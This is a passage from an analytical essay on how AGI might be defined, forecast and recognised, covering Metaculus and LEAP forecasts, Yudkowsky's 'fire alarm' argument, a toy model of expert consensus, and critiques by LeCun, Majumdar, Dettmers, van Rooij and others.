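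The 20-year gap between Metaculus's 2030 and LEAP's 2050 is a poor measure of how much the two groups disagree about AI, because they were forecasting different things. Metaculus's tests include building a model car, writing short programs and passing a long Turing test, and a machine that can do all of these could still be worse at accounting than most accountants. LEAP's definition does not require a robot. LEAP panellists were also predicting a vote, which could come years after a system first met the definition.

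A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers can settle either Metaculus question, but when people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. A list of tasks leaves these three people much less to decide than the phrase "most economically valuable work" left to OpenAI's board, though they would still have to judge whether a particular Turing test was hard enough.

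### How good the forecasters have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd says he underestimated it too.

LEAP's own forecasts fit this pattern. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. About a year later, Claude and Levent Alpöge announced their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. A 60 per cent forecast allows for an early success, but success in the first of fifteen years suggests that the experts expected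 slower progress.

In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. While the survey was still open, the research organisation METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

These errors suggest that a system meeting LEAP's definition could arrive well before 2050. They are weaker evidence of when a majority would accept that it had arrived, because experts who underestimate progress may also be slow to acknowledge it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reviews forecasts by five kinds of expert and concludes that none is especially reliable, and that the forecasts neither establish that AGI will come soon nor rule it out.

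### Arrival without an event

Some people who work on AI expect AGI to have no identifiable moment of arrival for a panel to vote on. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy said he had looked for the effects of the computer and the iPhone in GDP figures and could not find them. He argued that such inventions spread so gradually that their effects blend into the same steady growth of about 2 per cent a year. He expects the same of AI, which he sees as the latest stage of centuries of automation.

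Patel objected that AGI would be different because it would supply labour itself, and that growth had sped up before, during the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy doubted that there would be a sudden jump. Even if he is right, his evidence shows only that nobody will be able to date AGI's arrival from economic statistics. The iPhone had no visible effect on GDP either, but the year of its launch is known.

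AGI may be harder to date than the iPhone because its abilities arrive separately. Sam Altman said on Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology podcast in December 2025 that AGI had gone "whooshing by" with less effect on the world than people had expected. He described a fuzzy period in which a growing number of people think AGI exists while others still don't. On this account, people agree that AGI has arrived only after the event, and nobody can say exactly when it happened.

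The remark also suited Altman, because a company that says AGI has already arrived does not have to demonstrate it. He named no system that qualified as AGI. Nine months later, Greg Brockman, who had also stopped expecting AGI to arrive in a single moment, dated its creation to around the launch of Astra. If the two OpenAI leaders meant the same thing by AGI, their dates for it differ by at least nine months.

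If the judges accept a system as AGI, Metaculus's rules date AGI to the day someone first publicly described the system's abilities, even if the ruling comes much later. In late October 2026, forecasters on the easier question put a 25 per cent chance on dates up to 23 September. Taken at face value, this means they thought a qualifying system might already have been announced without anyone having established that it qualified. But some of them may not have updated their forecasts.

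### The missing fire alarm

Karpathy sees the lack of a marked event as a reason to expect continuity, but the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers it a danger. His 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" begins with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students completed a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. In five of the eight groups of three students, nobody did. When two of the three people in the room were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 per cent of the real participants reported it.

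Each student was unsure what the smoke meant and looked to the others, who appeared calm because they were doing the same. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm solves this problem, even though most alarms are false and smoke coming under a door is stronger evidence of a fire. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, which game theorists call common knowledge, so people can leave without fear of looking foolish.

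Yudkowsky predicted that no event would do this for AGI, and that most experts would keep thinking it was far away until very late. He pointed out that Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years off, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, but he ran the first one three years later. These examples show that even the people closest to an invention can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens, because people rarely remember the inventors whose pessimistic forecasts were right.

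His account of common knowledge is more convincing. An expert may privately think a system is AGI but stay silent because colleagues seem unimpressed, and those colleagues may be silent for the same reason. A survey like LEAP can help because it collects individual answers and publishes the totals. If 60 per cent of a respected panel said AGI existed, the announcement might itself act as the alarm.

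People can also act without agreeing on whether AGI exists. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that AI executives jointly called for a slowdown in research, and that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. This weakens the claim that people won't act without a signal, although one cancelled release is a small response if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky believes.

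### How quickly agreement could spread

A simple model shows how long agreement might take. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Suppose AI capability is a single quantity, and each expert has a threshold at which they would call a system AGI. The thresholds follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The share of experts who agree is

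share = Φ((capability − average threshold) / 10)

where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Ten per cent of experts agree when capability is 12.8 points below the average threshold, and 90 per cent agree when it is 12.8 points above. Capability therefore has to gain 25.6 points on the thresholds. If it rises 15 points a year and the thresholds stay put, this takes about 1.7 years.

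Suppose experts also raise their thresholds by 10 points a year, perhaps because they learn from the failures of earlier systems or because of the AI effect. Capability then gains only five points a year on the thresholds, so agreement takes about 5.1 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. If thresholds rise by 15 points a year, the share of experts who agree never changes. The table shows this share in each case, starting from 10 per cent.

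| Years later | Fixed thresholds | Thresholds rise 10 a year | Thresholds rise 15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 59 | 22 | 10 |
| 2 | 96 | 39 | 10 |
| 3 | Over 99 | 59 | 10 |
| 4 | Over 99 | 76 | 10 |
| 5 | Over 99 | 89 | 10 |

With fixed thresholds, an annual survey would find a small minority of experts recognising AGI one year, a clear majority the next and near-unanimity the year after that, even though capability rose at the same steady rate throughout. A rapid change of opinion is therefore weak evidence of a breakthrough. Slow agreement is equally weak evidence of slow progress, because in the table it results entirely from rising thresholds.

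Fast agreement also gives little warning. Suppose a government needs two years to prepare and wants to be ready when a majority of experts agree. It would have to start when only about one expert in 700 accepted that AGI existed if thresholds were fixed, or when 16 per cent did if thresholds rose 10 points a year. The model therefore supports Yudkowsky's warning most strongly when thresholds are fixed, which is also when consensus looks most decisive once it begins.

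The times depend on how much experts differ. Doubling the standard deviation to 20 points doubles all of them, to 3.4 years in the fast case and 10.3 in the slow one. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Those experts were disagreeing about what will happen rather than what to call it, but their forecasts give no reason to expect the thresholds to be close together.

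A bell curve also leaves out people who would never agree. Edward Feser would not accept any performance as proof of intelligence, so he has no threshold. If 15 per cent of a panel shared his view, agreement could never exceed 85 per cent, though a majority would still be possible.

The model also assumes that experts ignore one another, an assumption Yudkowsky rejects. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot unprompted, another will riot if one person already is, another if two are, and so on up to 99. The first rioter sets off the second, and so on until everyone has joined in. But if the person who needed one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, only one person riots. Two panels with almost identical opinions could likewise reach very different levels of public agreement if their members were waiting for each other to agree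 first.

### Agreement as evidence

One objection to defining AGI by agreement is that expert consensus might be evidence that a system is AGI, but it cannot make the system AGI. Most geologists rejected continental drift until the 1960s, even though the continents had been moving all along. Turing made a related point when he dismissed using an opinion poll to settle whether machines can think.

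The objection is correct. If AGI meant whatever most experts call AGI, a panellist asked whether it existed could only guess how the others would vote, and they would be guessing too. LEAP avoids this because it defines AGI by performance and cost, and uses the vote to establish whether a system has met those conditions. titotal's calculation makes sense for the same reason, since a panel could not wrongly announce AGI if its vote defined AGI.

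Experts have more authority over what "AGI" means than over whether a system meets the definition. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. No observation could have shown that the old usage was mistaken, and astronomers were entitled to choose a more useful one. But once they had decided that a planet must have cleared other objects from around its orbit, whether Pluto qualified depended on its surroundings. AI experts could similarly agree to leave physical skill out of the definition of AGI, but if they required a system to be better than nine in ten accountants, whether it qualified would depend on its performance.

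A vote's value as evidence depends on what the voters have examined. If a hundred experts have all read the same benchmark results, their vote adds little to the benchmark, but it would add much more if they had tested the system separately in different occupations. LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so no panellist could test a system in all of them, and a well-run panel would have to divide the work.

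Panellists' reasons for their votes can be more informative than the vote total. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words in which LEAP participants explained their forecasts, so the institute already has a way to collect such reasons. Suppose 60 per cent of a panel accepted that a system was AGI. If the other 40 per cent had found ordinary office jobs that it could not do, the system would not meet LEAP's definition and the majority would be wrong. If they agreed with the majority about what the system could do but thought that AGI ought to include a body, the two groups would disagree only about what "AGI" means.

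## The case that AGI is an unworkable idea

Some experts would refuse to vote on whether AGI exists because they think the idea itself is flawed. They object that the concept is incoherent or useless as a goal, that no test could establish that a system is AGI, or that nobody can build one. It is hard to hold all three views at once, because anyone who claims to show that AGI is impossible has to say what it is, and so can't also maintain that the term is meaningless. Fletcher and Khan (2026) make a similar point in *Pathways to AGI* about people such as the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, who assume that AGI can be defined when they deny that it is achievable.

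### Whether people have general intelligence

The most direct recent attack on the concept is *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun (2026). They argue that AGI takes the human mind as its model of generality, although the human mind is specialised. Evolution made people good at what kept them alive, such as moving around, understanding what they see and making plans. People don't notice tasks outside this range, so they mistake their abilities for general ones.

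The main example Goldfeder and his colleagues give is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. Since software that beats him is now easy to write, they conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is merely much better than most. The example shows that people fall well short of the highest possible level at chess, but not that their intelligence is narrow, because a chess champion can also learn to cook, keep accounts and speak another language.

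A better argument is that human intelligence is not universal, because people could not learn most possible tasks. For example, an 8-by-8 grid of black and white squares has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns. Most rules for labelling these patterns yes or no have no regularity, so learning one would mean memorising a separate answer for each pattern. That is about 180,000 answers for every synapse in a human brain, which has roughly 10¹⁴ of them. But no machine of a realistic size could learn most of these rules either, and nobody would want it to. The rules worth learning, such as whether a pattern forms a letter, have regularities that make them easier to learn.

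LeCun had already started a public argument about this in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he used the phrase on a podcast, and that Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to Hassabis, LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention.

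Hassabis is right that "general" need not mean "universal". A general practitioner treats a wide range of illnesses but doesn't perform brain surgery. His comparison with a Turing machine, however, doesn't establish general intelligence, because an old home computer could also run any program with enough time and memory, and it isn't generally intelligent. The useful meaning of "general intelligence" is the ability to learn a wide range of worthwhile tasks in a realistic time. LeCun and his co-authors accept that people have this ability, so their dispute with Hassabis is mostly about what to call it.

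### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and his colleagues say that a good definition must describe something achievable, be consistent and allow people to measure progress. They reject Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, which covers every computable environment, as unachievable. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every possible problem.

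To see why, suppose a forager knows whether three kinds of berry are poisonous and has to guess about a fourth. If every arrangement of poisonous and safe berries were equally likely, the fourth would be as likely to be poisonous as safe whatever she knew about the others, and any method of guessing would be right half the time. Foragers do better because similar berries tend to have similar effects. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that excels in every imaginable world, but most definitions of AGI require only the ability to do the tasks that people can do in this one.

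Goldfeder and his colleagues call definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because they claim to be general but cover only what humans do. They argue that this is more than a quibble about a word, because the word names the goal of a whole field, and that imitating people is too narrow a goal for AI. Ben Goertzel also told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". These objections are a good reason to consider other goals, but they don't show that asking whether a machine can match a well-educated adult is contradictory.

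Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. This measure avoids an endless checklist of abilities and would expose a system that had only practised for the test.

Learning speed is hard to interpret without knowing what the learner already knew. If one system learns Italian in a day after years of training on Spanish, and another takes a week with no knowledge of any related language, the slower one may be the better learner. François Chollet's measure, which SAI resembles, adjusts for earlier knowledge and practice. Evaluators must still choose which new tasks to set. Goldfeder and his colleagues exclude useless tasks but leave "utility" undefined, so SAI depends on the same kind of judgement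 as OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work". In their abstract, they require superiority at anything important that people can do, but in their formal definition they require it at any human task.

Some critics of the idea of AGI are confident that specialists will beat generalists, because any system has limited resources. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on one problem, and these critics doubt that a system that also folded laundry could do as well. But they accept that a broad system might match specialists by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. Such a system could still be AGI, since most definitions don't specify how a system must work internally.

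### A goal, a milestone or a marketing term

Other critics focus less on whether humans are general than on how pursuing AGI affects research. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps". Using the same word gives researchers an illusion of agreement. Pursuing AGI worsens existing scientific weaknesses, because vague claims are hard to test, and makes choices about values look purely technical. A goal may win support for reasons that have little to do with its merits, such as the money behind it. The promise of generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for. The people who set the goal tend to exclude other disciplines and the communities that AI affects.

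Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that a wider group of people choose more specific and more varied goals. The best reply is that a vague ambition can still inspire precise work. Medical researchers want to improve health, which is at least as hard to define as intelligence, but they test particular treatments for particular diseases. Anyone who replies this way accepts most of the recommendations. The criticism is also limited, because a poor research goal can still describe something real. Even if researchers decide that AGI isn't worth pursuing, they might later find that someone has built it.

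Hanna and Bender (2025) are harsher in *The Myth of AGI*. They call AGI a "vague signifier" whose definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the people trying to build it, and say the term helps technology executives avoid accountability while collecting investment and public money. They cite Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he had no pithy, one-sentence definition. Their argument is a strong reason not to let a company judge its own claim to have built AGI, but a weaker reason to reject the concept, since an independent body could adopt a definition that favoured nobody in particular.

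In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AGI's arrival wouldn't be obvious because it marks no sudden change in AI systems or their effects on the world. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, whose first use made both the capability and its effects clear. A capable AI system, they say, transforms an industry only after firms have built products around it, reorganised their work and learned to manage the risks, which can take decades. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

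One exception was a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft that could have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft if AGI was declared, but the companies have since removed it. Otherwise, events in 2026 mostly fit the argument, since OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for a verdict on AGI. But Kapoor and Narayanan overstate their case if they mean that slow adoption makes the capability itself unimportant. A system that could replace most office workers would matter to a government planning its tax revenue, even if firms needed 20 years to install it.

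Some people in the industry prefer to define AI's effects directly. Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" favoured by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes for a particular job if an employer who doesn't know what it is decides to hire it. Mann would use the term "transformative AI" once agents could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by how much money they involve. An evaluator could count the jobs for which agents pass, although a hiring decision after a trial period is little evidence of how an agent would perform over years of work.

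Sam Altman's view of the term AGI changed quickly. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, recalls that Altman was confident in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. By August, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super useful term'* (2025), he thought rapid progress was making the concept harder to define. In 2026, on the Sources podcast, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

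Information Age reports that in the same podcast Altman said AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance. He said people at OpenAI talked more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". AGI could be close even if it is poorly defined, just as a traveller can be close to a place without knowing its boundary. But nothing could be close to AGI if the term were wholly meaningless. "Superintelligence" raises the same questions about which abilities count and whom the system must surpass.

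### General at which tasks?

The claim that no test could settle the matter has a mathematical version. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is AGI" is an incomplete statement. He writes it instead as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the system, T is the set of possible tasks, and μ is the distribution of tasks, which specifies how likely each one is to come up. Π is the scoring rule, and B is the budget of computing power, memory, time and tools. To qualify, a system must meet nine conditions. For example, it must learn from experience, combine its skills, cope with small changes to a task and judge its own chances of success. The condition for breadth is

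P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

This means that, for a task drawn at random from the distribution, the system must score θ or better with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.

Majumdar's first result is that whether a system counts as general depends on the distribution of tasks. Suppose a system can draft contracts and write software but can't read diagrams, and that δ is 5 per cent. It passes the breadth condition if one task in 100 involves a diagram, but fails if one in five does. The proof uses an extreme case, in which one distribution contains only a task the system does well and another contains only a task it does badly. The result is correct but modest, because any examination would give different results if the examiner changed the questions enough.

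He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from being AGI, which would make any verdict fragile. His theorem is weaker than that, because it guarantees failure only when the change is larger than the tolerated failure rate. If a system fails 20 of 1,000 equally likely tasks and the limit is 50, someone would have to replace 31 of the tasks it can do with tasks it can't before it failed the condition. One replacement would be enough if it already failed exactly 50, but every pass mark has borderline cases like this.

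A related theorem on robustness contains an error. Majumdar says that a system violates the robustness condition if a permitted change to the tasks ever lowers its performance too much. But the condition allows some failures. If the tolerance is 5 per cent and a change causes a serious drop on 1 per cent of tasks, the system still satisfies the condition.

The practical risk remains, because customers may bring tasks that differ greatly from those in a test. An evaluator can state which tasks the verdict covers and test unusual ones more heavily. Majumdar calls forecasts of AGI "category errors" when they leave the tasks unspecified. The LEAP forecasts largely avoid this objection, because their definition specifies the tasks.

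### A theorem about all programs

Majumdar's most ambitious result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI. He relies on Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

A certifier that could always tell correctly whether a program is AGI could also tell whether any given program eventually stops. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then, if P stops, behaves exactly like a known AGI. The new program is AGI if P stops and does nothing useful if P runs forever, so the certifier's verdict on it would reveal whether P stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the certifier can't exist.

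The result applies only to a certifier that always gives an answer, never makes a mistake and handles every system in the class. Majumdar also assumes that at least one system in the class is AGI and at least one is not, so his theorem can't show that AGI is impossible.

Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's own definition requires systems to stay within a fixed budget. A system that spent a million years running P before starting work would exceed any reasonable budget. If a system has a time limit, a certifier can run it on a task until the time is up and see what it does. With a finite list of tasks, the certifier could in principle test them all, though this might take far too long to be practical. Majumdar doesn't show that Rice's theorem still applies to systems with such limits.

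Even where Rice's theorem applies, it does not rule out certifying a particular system as AGI. No single procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop, but it is easy to tell that a program that prints the numbers from one to ten will stop. Certifying a system as AGI is much harder than checking such a program.

Evaluators usually want strong evidence rather than certainty, and sampling can provide it. If a system fails more than 5 per cent of the tasks in a distribution, its chance of passing 59 randomly chosen tasks in a row is less than 5 per cent. Passing all 59 is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is no higher than 5 per cent. This inference requires that the tasks represent the work that matters, the scoring is accurate, and the system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Meeting these conditions poses serious practical problems, but evaluators can reduce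 them with better tests.

Majumdar also concludes that a system can't safely base its own improvement on a certificate that its successor is AGI. This matters only if the system needs such a certificate. It could write a new version of itself and measure speed and error rates to check that the new version is better, without deciding whether either version is AGI.

### Physical limits and the cost of progress

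Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run AI models efficiently, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that people who expect AGI forget that computation is physical. A chip has to move data as well as calculate with it, and moving data farther takes more time and energy. In his view, chipmakers have already made most of the easy improvements, and each of the remaining ones, such as using less precise numbers, can be made only once.

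Dettmers adds that equal steps of progress require exponentially growing resources. If each step cost ten times as much as the last, for example, a $1 billion project would cost $100 trillion after five steps, about the world's annual economic output. He expected the gains from building larger systems to run out within a few years. He also counts physical work as part of AGI, and robots need training data that is slow and expensive to collect.

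Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, replied in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025). He argued that developers use existing chips inefficiently, and that the models of the time were trained on older, smaller clusters of computers than those already under construction. Both men could be right, since progress can have a limit that nobody has yet reached. The important question is whether that limit lies below human ability. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence is physically possible at low power, but that doesn't show that today's kinds of chip can achieve it.

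The results of 2026 are evidence against an early halt in progress. OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. These results don't refute Dettmers's economic argument, because he expected greater spending to keep producing progress for a while, and training Astra took an enormous number of chips. They also don't show that robots can do most physical work, though many definitions of AGI don't require that.

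LeCun makes a narrower claim, that today's methods won't lead to human-level intelligence. According to Fortune (2026), he and Hassabis both said at Davos in January 2026 that large language models were not a path to it, and Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" AGI. Neither was saying that AGI couldn't be built. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Hassabis later told Google's annual developer conference that AGI was possible within five years.

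Goldfeder and colleagues repeat one of LeCun's arguments against language models, which write text one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of being wrong, the probability that *n* pieces are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, this is about 37 per cent for 100 pieces and less than 1 per cent for 500.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them. In Levent Alpöge and Claude's 17-million-line proof, even a one-in-a-million chance of error per line would have left only about a one-in-24-million chance of getting every line right without corrections. Software that checks each step lets a system find its errors and try again. This works best in mathematics and programming, where software can often detect errors. LeCun's reply to Musk, that machines still can't learn to drive as teenagers do, concerns a task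 in which mistakes are harder to undo.

### The intractability proof

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that engineers can't create human-like AI by training it on data in any practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer who can collect examples of how people behave in different situations and may use any learning method she likes. She has to find a program of limited size that is somewhat better than random choice at responding as a person might.

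Van Rooij and her colleagues show that a fast method that always succeeded at this would also give a fast way to solve the hardest problems in a large class known as NP. Most computer scientists believe that there is no fast way to solve those problems. The time needed is thought to grow so quickly with the size of the problem that even vast computing power is soon not enough. They conclude that AI systems built in the near future can at best be "decoys" of human thought.

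Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and responses. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern of behaviour that a short program could produce. Human behaviour is only one such pattern, or a family of them, and might be much easier to learn than the hardest ones. He says a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the kinds of pattern that particular learning systems learn easily.

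Finding the shortest tour of a set of towns is one of these hard problems in general, yet mathematicians have solved it for maps with tens of thousands of towns. The proof also uses nothing specific to people, so if it showed that a machine can't learn human behaviour, the same reasoning would seem to show that a machine can't learn to read handwriting, which machines have done for decades.

No result from 2026 could refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns how difficulty grows as problems get larger. But that year's systems make its practical conclusion less plausible. Astra learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than the median human player, and language models produce humanlike responses far more often than they would by chance. Calling such systems "decoys" may be fair if the goal is to explain how people think, but AGI requires a machine to do what people can do, by whatever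 means.

### Vague borders

Most of the evidence about AGI's competing definitions shows that the term is vague, or that people use it for several related things, not that it is incoherent. "The largest whole number" is an incoherent concept, since adding one always gives a larger number. "Mountain" is only vague. Nobody can say exactly how high a hill must be to count as one, but Everest is still a mountain.

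Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, compares progress towards AGI to driving towards a region with vague borders. Somebody driving from Paris to the Alps can't name the metre at which the mountains begin, but she can tell that she is getting closer, and by Chamonix she has no doubt that she has arrived. In the same way, people could know that AI was approaching general intelligence, and prepare for it, without agreeing on a boundary.

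Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term worked well when AGI was far off, because it distinguished broad ambitions from narrow programs. She thinks it is much less useful now that the differences between definitions matter, and writes that expecting to "know it when we see it" is "patently not working". Her objection is compatible with Irving's comparison, because a destination can be clear enough to choose a direction but too vague to decide when a contract payment ends.

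The comparison has a weakness, because it suggests that everyone has the same region in mind. A system with uneven abilities may easily qualify as AGI under one definition and fall far short under another. More progress might not resolve the disagreement unless it also filled in the missing abilities.

### A concept that people keep contesting

In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested". Two people may know the same facts about a country but disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares most about free elections and the other about equality. Calling a country a democracy also praises it, so each has a reason to defend their own standard. Gallie thought such disputes could be reasonable even though no evidence would end them.

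J. E. Aguilera Briones applies Gallie's idea to AGI in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. "Intelligence" is a term of approval for something with many parts, new cases can change how people use the term, and rival groups know they disagree. He leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, particularly the condition that rivals recognise a shared original example. The human mind is the obvious candidate. Hassabis treats it as the only proof that general intelligence is possible, but LeCun and his co-authors deny that it is general.

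If Gallie's description fits even partly, better machines alone won't produce agreement on a definition. Aguilera Briones therefore proposes comparing definitions by whether they give a workable test, require breadth, specify whether the system must act autonomously, set a standard of comparison and stay stable over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it and who may change the rules.

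He applied the procedure to the claim that generative AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the scores for human cognitive abilities and Chollet's measure of learning. The result was unclear under the economic definitions because there was too little evidence of AI replacing workers. He chose the definitions and scored them himself, so others still need to check whether they would reach the same results.

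Aguilera Briones points out that a definition can serve different purposes. Researchers who only need a common vocabulary can tolerate vagueness. False alarms are acceptable in a safety rule, because its purpose is to make people act early. Forecasters need something they can measure, and a court or regulator needs a definition that independent judges will apply the same way and that an interested party can't easily manipulate.

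The first complaint is right only in a limited sense, that "AGI" on its own is too vague to serve as a research target or a legal trigger. The arguments don't show that the concept is incoherent. Majumdar's mathematics gives evaluators good reason to specify the tasks, but they can still test a system once they have done so. Nobody has proved that AGI is impossible to build, and whether current methods can achieve it is still an empirical question.
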